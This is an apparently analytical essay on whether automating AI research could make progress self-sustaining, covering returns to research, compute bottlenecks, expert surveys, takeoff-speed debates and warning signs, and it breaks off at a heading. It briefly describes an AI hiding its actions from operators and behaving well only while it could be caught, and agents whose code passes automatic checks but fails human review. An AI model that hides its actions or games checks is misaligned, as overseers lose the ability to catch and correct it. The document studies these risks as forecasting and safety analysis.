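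## When faster progress becomes self-sustaining

AI progress at Anthropic could double in speed and then stay at that speed for years, or it could keep accelerating. Progress is self-sustaining if each gain in AI research ability produces enough further gain to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Self-sustaining progress keeps accelerating even if nobody adds staff or chips. Otherwise, progress slows once a company stops adding them.

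### How long the next doubling takes

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out a simple version of the condition in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They assume that AI systems already do all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed, so only software can improve. Software here means everything except hardware, including training methods, data and scaffolding. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

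More researchers work faster, but they find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. In Eth and Davidson's example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and efficiency doubles after two papers, or two months. Two researchers can then run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The dividing line is four papers, which two researchers write in the same two months as the first doubling took.

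The general rule uses a number r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. For efficiency to double once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. The workforce doing it is twice as large, which gives:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

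Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 24.0 | 87 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 48 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 34 |

When r stays above 1, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time, about 110 months at r = 1.2 and 41 months at r = 2. Real progress would hit physical limits first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that such growth requires the generation time (the time one turn of the improvement loop takes) to shrink rapidly towards zero.

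### Why the first doublings give little warning

Two doublings would be enough to tell r = 0.8 from r = 1.2 if observers could time them exactly, since the second takes 14.3 months at r = 0.8 and 10.7 months at r = 1.2, but nobody can time them that well. Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. With that much uncertainty after eleven years of data, observers could easily miss a difference of 3.6 months in a single doubling.

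Steeper courses are easier to recognise, but they leave less time. At r = 2, the third doubling takes half as long as the first, which would be hard to overlook, but only 14.5 months of the series remain when it ends at 26.5 months. At r = 1.2, explosive progress is harder to tell from progress that is fading, but about six and a half years remain when the third doubling ends at 32 months.

This is less reassuring if the first doubling is much shorter than a year. Eth and Davidson put the recent doubling time at about six months and guess that full automation could cut it to a month or two, because the chips that train a leading model can afterwards run many copies of it. In 2025 they estimated that the number of copies was probably in the hundreds of thousands and would soon be in the millions. The copies might be slow at first. If each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of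 an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

Suppose software has been doubling in quality every six months, and the next doubling takes only one. At r = 0.7, the four after that take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as good in under a year. At r = 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes about 81 days. The initial speedup is the same in both cases, so it shows that a large new workforce is contributing, but not whether progress will keep accelerating. Even the case where progress slows would be alarming for a while. Eth and Davidson think its first year might roughly match today's annual progress from software and hardware combined, and it would start from systems that can already do all AI research.

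### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, which is an unusual advantage in a warning sign. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compared a median improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. That gives an r of about 4, though they advise taking it with "an especially large grain of salt".

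These figures mostly measure how little compute software needs to do a fixed task. They leave out gains from scaffolding and other improvements made after training, and most of the value of new abilities. Eth and Davidson think that each omission could plausibly double r, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical figures come from a time when researchers had more compute every year.

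At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress slows quickly, while at r = 2 each takes 29% less time than the last. The best guess for r therefore allows either outcome. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is "at least decently likely", but the adjustments behind this conclusion are judgements rather than measurements. They also expect r to fall eventually, reaching zero when software is as good as fixed hardware allows. Nobody knows how much software could improve beyond the first fully automated researchers before reaching that limit.

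### Would experiments run short of compute?

A larger AI workforce would also need chips for its experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the number of AI researchers doubles while the chips stay the same, each researcher has half as much compute for experiments.

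Suppose that labour and experiments contribute equally to research, so that doubling labour alone raises research output by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 0.5) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up only if r is above 2. The shortage of compute makes an explosion as hard to reach as if r were half as large, and Eth and Davidson's adjustment is the same size.

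The main reply is that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. If efficiency doubles, an experiment on a model of a given ability needs half the compute, so the same chips can run twice as many. Labour and experiments then both double, and the threshold returns to 1. But this works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments on models of the same ability. Being able to train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop would be of little use to a company whose open questions concern models thousands of times larger.

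The evidence is mixed. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, so small experiments can reveal a lot about large models. Eth and Davidson add that abundant AI researchers could catch bugs before a run, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and work on improvements that need little compute, such as scaffolding. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a study estimating that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best new methods help only at large scale, small experiments will miss them, and a company with a fixed supply of chips will gain little even if it finds them.

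Cunningham and colleagues also report that an attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Since that would be expensive, companies could instead ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers' guesses could be badly wrong, as developers' guesses about their own speed were in METR's 2025 trial. Rough answers would still help, because much of the disagreement about r is about how well labour can replace compute.

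Hardware can grow too, because better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this economic loop alongside the technological one and find that growth becomes explosive if the two together overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to unlimited growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Sceptics doubt that it will, and the model isn't evidence against them, since it only shows what would follow from rapid automation.

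### The condition while people still do much of the work

Eth and Davidson's rule applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham, of METR, and colleagues derived a condition for the present, when AI does only part of it. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Under their condition, this loop is self-sustaining if a gain is larger after one pass through the loop than it was at the start.

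Economists measure each step with an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

The first factor measures the same thing as r, the return to research. If AI does all the research and the workforce doubles each time efficiency doubles, the other two factors multiply to 1, and the condition reduces to Eth and Davidson's, r > 1.

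Cunningham and colleagues put the current value of r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each been roughly tripling every year. At r = 1, making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient takes 2.7 times as much research effort. That efficiency gain adds about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index, which they use to measure capability. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 6.5-point gain raises research effort 2.7-fold, or by roughly 15% per point.

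They then estimated how much each point had actually added. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. By April 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is:

4^(1/16) = 1.09

Each point therefore added about 9%, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but that the loop seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which would put the loop even further below the threshold.

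The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 9% is an average, and AI's contribution to research has grown quickly. If the first 8 points had added nothing, the last 8 would have added 19% each, and the loop would already have crossed the threshold. The conclusion depends just as much on the value of r. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the observed 9%. But research inputs may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would lower r and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

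Even an accurate reading above the threshold could be a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model training that are easy to check until they can't be improved further. For example, if the code that controls the chips already achieves half of their possible speed, AI can at most double its efficiency. AI could also get rapidly better at optimising algorithms without becoming much more useful for other work. To distinguish a spurt from an explosion, observers would have to know which parts of training AI was improving and how much further each could improve.

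### A threshold that no model's score can mark

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes a similar threshold with a "recursive reproduction number". The idea resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which spreads if each infected person infects more than one other. In AI research, the number depends on how much a gain in capability could raise research productivity, what share of that increase survives testing and integration into the next system, and how much harder further progress becomes:

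reproduction number = potential gain × share that survives ÷ added difficulty

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small improvement could raise a company's research productivity by 12%, that the company achieves 75% of this gain in practice, and that the next improvement is 10% harder to find. The reproduction number is 0.12 × 0.75 ÷ 0.10 = 0.9, so the effect of each improvement dies away. If the company then gets better at checking and using its AI's work and achieves 90% of the potential gain, the number rises to 1.08 and progress becomes self-sustaining, even though the AI model hasn't changed.

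Progress becomes self-sustaining at a stability boundary, where small gains stop dying away and begin to build on each other. This need not happen at any particular level of intelligence. That is a serious problem for using capability milestones as warnings, because testing a model can show roughly how much it could contribute to research, but not how well the company uses those contributions or how hard the next improvement will be.

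Fast progress is not a reliable sign of the boundary either. In the simplest version of the model, extra staff and compute speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so a company could advance very quickly while remaining below 1. A company that has just passed 1 might show only a slight acceleration at first, because the effect grows gradually from zero. METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before is compatible with a reproduction number above or below 1. The reproduction number can also fall below 1 again as research gets harder, which would end the self-sustaining period.

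Outside inspectors who examine only one company could miss the point at which progress becomes self-sustaining. Suppose that each improvement at either of two companies leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements at that company and 0.4 at the other, which copies the idea or hires the people who had it. Neither company's progress would sustain itself alone, because its reproduction number is below 1, but each improvement leads to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 further improvements across the two. Publishing research, sharing tools and moving between employers could have this effect across the industry. These results come from a mathematical model, and nobody has yet measured the reproduction number of a real company.

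### What experts expect

The most direct evidence on how experts would respond to a milestone comes from a small pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events in general. METR asked them for the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The survey measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

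The AI experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked how they would answer if AI had passed certain tests. If AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median would barely change, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' would more than double, to 18%. Neither group thought that beating people on day-long research tasks would be very informative, since many expected AI to do that by 2027 anyway. Like the invented milestone A, it would happen in most futures, with or without a large acceleration.

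The groups disagreed more when the condition was stronger. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the AI experts surveyed thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. The medians could easily have been different, because there were 18 participants and some of their answers to certain questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The answers also don't give the probability of self-sustaining progress, since a threefold acceleration might be a single jump, like the one a large new AI workforce would cause even at r = 0.7.

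Longer interviews explain more about why researchers disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to autonomous developer, but their predictions differed after that. Sixteen had some technical doubts about explosive growth, and limited compute came up in 11 interviews. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

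In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers can watch unreleased systems improve, which gives them better evidence about the near future. But many joined because they already believed in rapid progress, and their employers benefit when investors believe in it too. Academics described a culture in which taking an intelligence explosion seriously could damage a person's reputation. Either group's view could therefore reflect its surroundings as well as the evidence. The sample is also self-selected, since only 25 of the 182 people invited were interviewed.

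When asked which milestones would change their minds, the researchers most often named coding ability, including the length of task that AI can complete. Others wanted to see AI discover a new algorithm or make researchers ten times as productive. These would all be signs of a stronger AI workforce, but they wouldn't establish whether that workforce was growing fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research, which determines whether progress sustains itself.

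*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) appeared in September 2026, with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among its co-authors. According to a summary of the same title from GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The summary adds that preliminary evidence suggests the resulting loop could overcome diminishing returns and compress years of progress into months or less.

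The paper presents this as a possibility that governments should prepare for. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, notes the paper's caveats that hardware limits, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could each slow or prevent an explosion. The company researchers signed in a personal capacity. Their support shows that senior people at the companies that might cause an explosion are concerned about one, but it adds no new measurement of r. The paper is also not fully independent of the earlier work, because Tom Davidson co-wrote it, the Forethought report and the economic model.

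Cunningham and colleagues cite Clark's May 2026 forecast of a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Such a system would make a closed loop possible, but if r were below 1, each doubling would still take longer than the last.

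## How gradual development and learning periods change the amount of warning

People who expect warning before recursive self-improvement usually assume one of two things. The first is that AI develops gradually, so people can study a weaker system before each powerful one arrives. The second is that a newly designed system takes a long time to learn, so people can watch its abilities grow. Either assumption could be true without the other. A new design might appear suddenly and then need years of teaching, or designs might improve gradually while each version learns all it needs in weeks.

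### A slightly worse system comes first

The best-known argument for gradual development comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who debated it with Yudkowsky (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, because it would bring almost as much economic growth and military power. People would therefore have some experience with very powerful AI before the incredibly intelligent system arrived.

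Christiano made this testable by predicting that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which nobody would overlook because the usual rate is about 3%. Writers on AI call this scenario a slow takeoff. The forum post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* considers a slow takeoff more likely to end well than a fast one, but not safer in every respect.

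Even if Christiano is right about the economy, a boom may come too late to give warning of a closed loop, because companies can use their best systems for AI research before other businesses adopt them. Anthropic's progress has already roughly doubled in speed, while the world economy is growing much more slowly than 19% a year.

### How a continuous process can look abrupt

Yudkowsky accepts that some weaker system will come first but denies that it must have nearly the same effect. He expects that after any sudden takeoff, people will find earlier systems that, in hindsight, foreshadowed it. Such a system gives little warning if it appears only hours before the takeoff, or if nobody recognises it as a precursor at the time.

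One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. There was indeed a reactor that was almost able to sustain a chain reaction, but it existed only an hour earlier. The physics is the same as for the reproduction number of AI research. If each fission causes k further fissions on average, and k is below 1, a single fission leads to this many in total:

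total = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

The total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. Once k passes 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. A tiny, smooth change in k therefore turns a reactor that does almost nothing into one that runs by itself.

But this example also shows how to get warning of an abrupt change. Unlike power output, 1 ÷ total falls steadily towards zero, from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, so anyone tracking it can estimate when the reactor will become self-sustaining. Observers of AI don't yet have the measurements to make a similar estimate.

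Yudkowsky gives other reasons why a small improvement can have a large effect. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, contained few new ideas compared with earlier AI, but it broke the trend in playing strength. Obstacles elsewhere can also hide progress. If AI cuts the time to design a vaccine from a day to an hour, patients notice no difference, because testing and approval take far longer. An AI's incentives can change suddenly too. A system that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators has reason to behave well, since they would probably catch it misbehaving, but it loses that reason once it can hide all of them. Observers who judge the system by its behaviour might see no sign of trouble until that last small gain in ability.

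Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. He argues that chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people but far less than 10% of their effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily in AI. Yudkowsky answers that evolution still produced a small change that made a brain far more general, so such changes must exist, and AI developers might find one too.

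The evidence from evolution shows that a large jump is possible, but not how likely one is when developers test and sell every intermediate version. Recent language models fit Christiano's view better, since their time horizons have grown over several years through many useful versions. But this doesn't mean the next important idea will fit the same trend.

### A smooth loss and a sudden skill

Abrupt gains can occur even within the steady progress of language models. Developers track a model's training loss, which is the average surprisal of the text it is learning to predict. The loss usually falls smoothly as training goes on, but many tasks require a long series of correct steps. If a task has 40 steps and the model averages a given surprisal on the correct ones, its chance of getting them all right is:

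P(success) = 2^(−40 × surprisal per step)

The table uses invented surprisals.

| Surprisal per step | Steps right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 bits | 87% | 0.4% |
| 0.15 bits | 90% | 1.6% |
| 0.10 bits | 93% | 6% |
| 0.05 bits | 97% | 25% |
| 0.01 bits | 99% | 76% |

A benchmark that counts only finished tasks shows almost no progress for the first three rows and then a sudden leap. Giving credit for each step would show slow improvement throughout and give observers much earlier notice. The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that the model can't correct its mistakes. A model that learns to correct them could improve even more suddenly.

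An average can also hide a real jump. Suppose a skill affects one in a thousand of the text fragments that a model predicts. If the model's probability for the right answer on those fragments rises from 1 in 32 to 1 in 2, their surprisal drops from 5 bits to 1. The overall loss falls by just 0.004 bits, which nobody would notice among the other changes. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that every skill is improving smoothly, and partial credit won't reveal a skill that no test covers.

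### A new kind of AI

Some AI safety researchers expect a sharper break, because they doubt that language models will ever become superhuman. They think language models are useful early because they imitate human text, but that imitation won't take them far beyond what people already know. The human brain shows that another kind of learning is possible, since humans invented farming, science and computers with a single brain design simple enough for a genome to specify.

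If somebody discovered a similar learning algorithm, its early versions might look worse than language models because they would have to develop human understanding themselves instead of copying it. Few people would pay attention until the new systems could do something that language models could not, and by then most of the hard work would be done. One researcher who holds this view guesses that 30 person-years of work or less would then be enough to reach superhuman AI, and expects training to take a couple of weeks, perhaps on a single gaming chip. Neither testing language models nor monitoring large data centres would give warning of such a system.

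The main reply, which resembles Christiano's argument, is that researchers would probably first find an inefficient version of the new algorithm and run it on a very large computer. They could also combine it with language models and use the result well before it was superhuman. If so, somebody would automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a gaming chip.

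A rough calculation supports the reply. Suppose the first useful version of a new algorithm needs 1,000 times as much compute as the final one. If efficiency tripled every year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues used for language models, closing that gap would take 6.3 years. Even at a tenfold gain each year, it would take three. But a new algorithm may have many easy improvements left, so its efficiency could rise much faster.

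The two sides also disagree about whether a half-finished version would work. Evolution built the brain through small changes, most of which presumably had to be useful at the time, so there should be useful partial versions. But researchers who copy the brain may not find its parts in that order. Similarly, someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though the many cruder engines that led to it did run.

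The reply is a reason to think a very abrupt change is less likely, but it depends on people using the weaker versions where others can see them. If a small group keeps its early results to itself, outsiders might not see the gradual development that took place.

### Gradual progress can still be fast

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The article describes an earlier forecast by Tom Davidson, who expected about three years to pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. This lead time of up to four years would leave time to respond, but only if people recognised the 20% milestone.

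The public also sees AI progress in larger steps than developers do, because it sees only the models that companies release. Ord warns that self-improvement could make the jump from one release to the next so large that society has no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Suppose a company's models gain 14 points a year on a capability index and it releases one every six months, so each release is 7 points better than the last. If progress became ten times as fast and the schedule stayed the same, each release would be 70 points better, even though development inside the company could be as gradual as before. That jump is more than four times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

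### The childhood of a machine

A learning period could give warning even if the design came as a surprise. The idea of such a period goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that people should program a child's mind and educate it instead of programming an adult mind. He compared the child's brain to a notebook with little mechanism and many blank pages, and assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

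Raising a child machine was attractive because it would take less labour than programming an adult one. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, recalls Turing's estimate that sixty programmers might write the adult program in fifty years, which is 3,000 person-years. Raising the child machine would take part of one adult's time for about twenty years, or less than 1% as much. I. J. Good imagined a similar upbringing in 1962. Teachers who spent twenty years with such a machine would have plenty of time to see what it could do.

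Hall also considered the time needed to learn a profession. People take years to grow up and then about a decade to become expert in a field such as AI programming. He thought unlimited self-improvement would need a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists, rather than one expert machine. For these reasons, he expected any takeoff to be slower than many people imagined.

But Hall also explains how this delay could disappear. If computers kept improving at their historical rate, then ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast on hardware of the same cost. Thirty years of growing up and professional training would then take:

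30 × 365 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 11 days

A machine's learning period gives a long warning only while the hardware is slow or the learning depends on something that can't speed up, such as conversation with a human teacher or an experiment in the physical world. Language models avoid most of the wait because they learn from existing text and developers can spread the training over many chips.

Machines have also learned skills in a different order than Hall predicted. He expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Today's systems are not human-level in every respect, but programming was one of the first skilled jobs they learned to do well. Someone who expected machines to master simple office work long before AI programming would have watched for the wrong milestone.

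### Why copying makes the warning come only once

Every human expert has to learn separately. If it takes 30 years to raise and train one AI researcher, a thousand researchers require 30,000 person-years of learning. With machines, a company has to train only the first one and can then make as many copies as its chips can run.

The first learning period gives warning only once. Suppose a machine takes ten years to become a good AI researcher, and people dismiss it during those years because it is still worse than a graduate student. A second copy would start with the skills the first one learned, so people wouldn't get another ten years of warning. The number of these machine researchers could go from one to a hundred thousand in the time it takes to load the software.

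Hall argues that a lone researcher can get stuck in one way of seeing a problem, while a scientific community escapes because its members have different biases. A thousand copies of one machine start with the same biases, so they may not form such a community. If research needs real variety, the company may have to train its systems separately, which would restore some of the delay. But nobody knows how much variety AI research needs, and giving copies different experiences may be quick.

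A more capable successor needs to learn again, because copying a system reproduces only what it can already do. For a modern model, this learning happens mostly in a training run. Developers can save the model at intervals during the run and test each saved version, so they could notice a dangerous ability before training ends. Outsiders usually can't run these tests, and developers will notice the ability only if they test for it.

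A system that can keep learning while it works may really be unable to pass a test when it is released but able to pass it three months later. The first result is then no longer reliable, so people need to repeat the test for as long as the system keeps learning.

### From training time to generation time

Generation time covers a full turn of the improvement loop, and a training run is only part of it. Suppose a company spends two months finding improvements, three months training the next model and one month testing it, for a generation time of six months. If AI speeds up the search tenfold, the generation time falls only to 0.2 + 3 + 1 = 4.2 months.

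In many mathematical models of an intelligence explosion, capability rises towards a vertical asymptote, meaning that it passes every finite level before a particular date. Ord shows that this most extreme kind of growth is possible only if the generation time, which is how long each turn of the loop takes, approaches zero quickly enough. Each turn adds only a finite amount of capability, so infinitely many turns must fit into a finite time.

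For example, if the first turn takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

If the turns instead take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also shrink toward zero, but their total length grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. The timing of the gains matters much more than their size. Capability could reach the asymptote by gaining a single point per turn if the turns shortened quickly enough, but with a fixed generation time it could not, even if each gain were vastly larger than the last.

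Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A system can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but these improvements soon run out if the model itself doesn't change. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Any minimum generation time would eventually end growth towards an asymptote.

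### What a three-month floor would do

A floor on the time per generation removes the asymptote, but it may not add much warning. The table uses the earlier example with r = 2, in which the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year. It assumes that each generation brings one doubling and takes at least three months.

| Doubling | Months without a floor | Months with a three-month floor |
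|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Third | 6 | 6 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 3 | 3 |
| Sixth | 2.1 | 3 |
| Seventh | 1.5 | 3 |
| Eighth | 1.1 | 3 |
| All eight | 38 | 43 |

The three-month floor on doubling time changes nothing for almost three years. After that, software efficiency keeps doubling every three months, or increasing 16-fold each year, until it reaches some other limit. Without the floor, the infinite series of doublings would end after 41 months. The floor would give people more time late in the process, when they might already be unable to keep up, but no extra time near the beginning.

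Nor does the floor limit the size of each improvement. Ord separates the two with this formula:

doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(improvement per generation)

If each three-month generation is four times as good as the last, the doubling time is 1.5 months, because a fourfold improvement is two doublings. If the improvement per generation keeps growing, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays at three months. A minimum generation time therefore guarantees people a regular interval to examine each new system, but the next system could be far more capable than the one they just examined.

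Observers also can't identify the final course from a few early measurements. If capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the monthly rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points, growth never reaches an asymptote, although the early figures may look as if it will. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, because those would show how far the loop had shortened. Even growth without an asymptote could be dangerous. If research ran at ten times its old speed and never accelerated again, it would still produce a decade of progress every year.

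### From a week's work to a year's work

Time horizons show how much these differences matter for lead time. Suppose the milestone is a 40-hour horizon, about one working week, and the event is a 2,000-hour horizon, about one working year. The horizon has to grow 50-fold:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 40) ≈ 5.6 doublings

At four months per doubling, the lead time is 22.6 months. The table compares this with two faster trajectories and shows the usable warning if noticing the milestone takes six months or a year and the response takes nine months.

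| Pace of doubling | Lead time | Usable warning, noticing takes 6 months | Usable warning, noticing takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months each | 22.6 months | 7.6 months | 1.6 months |
| 89 days each | 16.5 months | 1.5 months | none (4.5 months late) |
| 4 months at first, each 10% shorter than the last | about 18 months | about 3 months | none (about 3 months late) |

A year seems a reasonable time to allow for noticing, since the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was equivalent to more than fourteen months of progress.

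The course in the last row is the hardest to plan for because it starts exactly like the one in the first. After three doublings, the accelerating course is only about five weeks ahead of the steady one, a gap too small to detect with current measurements. By then, almost 11 of the accelerating course's 18 months have passed. Planners who relied on the four-month trend would expect over seven months of usable warning but get about three.

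METR's time-horizon scale could also produce a sudden rise by itself. Ord compares the time horizon to a machine's mean time between failures. A machine with a 2% chance of failing in any hour runs for 50 hours on average before it fails. At 1% it runs for 100 hours, at 0.5% for 200, and at zero it never fails. When the failure rate is already low, small reductions in it therefore add a lot of running time. A model's time horizon could rise sharply in the same way when the model became almost perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. The rise would then exaggerate how close AI was to recursive self-improvement.

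### The two assumptions together

The amount of warning depends on both how gradually AI develops and how long a new design takes to learn. The table below uses invented numbers. A recognisable weaker system appears 18 months before the design that could start recursive self-improvement if development is gradual, and one month before it if development is abrupt. The new design then needs either 24 months or one month to learn, and people need 15 months to notice and respond.

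Language models so far best fit the combination of gradual development and a short learning period. Turing's child machine would have a long learning period, as long as nobody can speed up its education. A brain-like system that trains in a couple of weeks would combine abrupt development with a short learning period. The learning period gives warning only if observers know about the system when its education begins, and only for the first system, since copies skip it.

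| | Long learning (24 months) | Short learning (1 month) |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual development (18 months)** | 18 + 24 − 15 = 27 months of usable warning, from both the weaker systems and the new one as it learns | 18 + 1 − 15 = 4 months, almost all of it from the weaker systems |
| **Abrupt development (1 month)** | 1 + 24 − 15 = 10 months, available once and only to people who can test the system while it learns | 1 + 1 − 15 = −13 months, so people must prepare the response before any sign appears |

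## Which signs can be monitored, and by whom

Language models have so far developed gradually and learned quickly. In the example above, that left only about four months of usable warning, so someone who noticed the sign four months late would have none. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, conclude that nobody has real-time indicators that would warn of rapid gains in AI capability. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, which human researchers checked and revised, but people who study the measurements directly also see large gaps. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen metrics and describe eleven as relatively neglected, at least in part.

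The signs fall into six groups, which should move in roughly this order: research skill in tests, use of AI inside companies, uplift, the split of compute and staff between people and AI, the slope of capability indices, and generation time. Staff hand work to AI once it is good enough, which saves them time and eventually lets them build better models sooner. The order can vary, however. Anthropic's progress, for example, may have sped up before AI contributed much to it.

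### Research skill in tests

Research skill should be the first sign to change, and it is the easiest to observe because anyone can run many of the tests on a released model. Forethought suggests that companies assess how far a new model could automate AI research, both before training it and before releasing it, and that they use the best available scaffolding to avoid underestimating the model.

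Scores can be too high if a model has seen the answers. Witkin reports that almost two-thirds of the tasks from HCAST, a collection METR used in its original time-horizon test, carried some risk of this, and that about a third had solutions in the models' training data. A model can also pass a test without doing usable work. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), an agent attempting real software tasks often wrote code that passed every automatic check, but its code very rarely satisfied a human reviewer.

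Low scores on whole research projects can also mislead. The forum post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* points out that a company can speed up research by automating parts of the process, which is easier than automating whole projects. Such scores are therefore better evidence of how far off a closed loop is than of the current pace of research.

Most tests cover programming, so Chan and colleagues want more tests of other research skills, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. They cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Such predictions test only a small part of research judgement, but researchers can score them automatically once they have tried both ideas.

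### Use of AI inside companies

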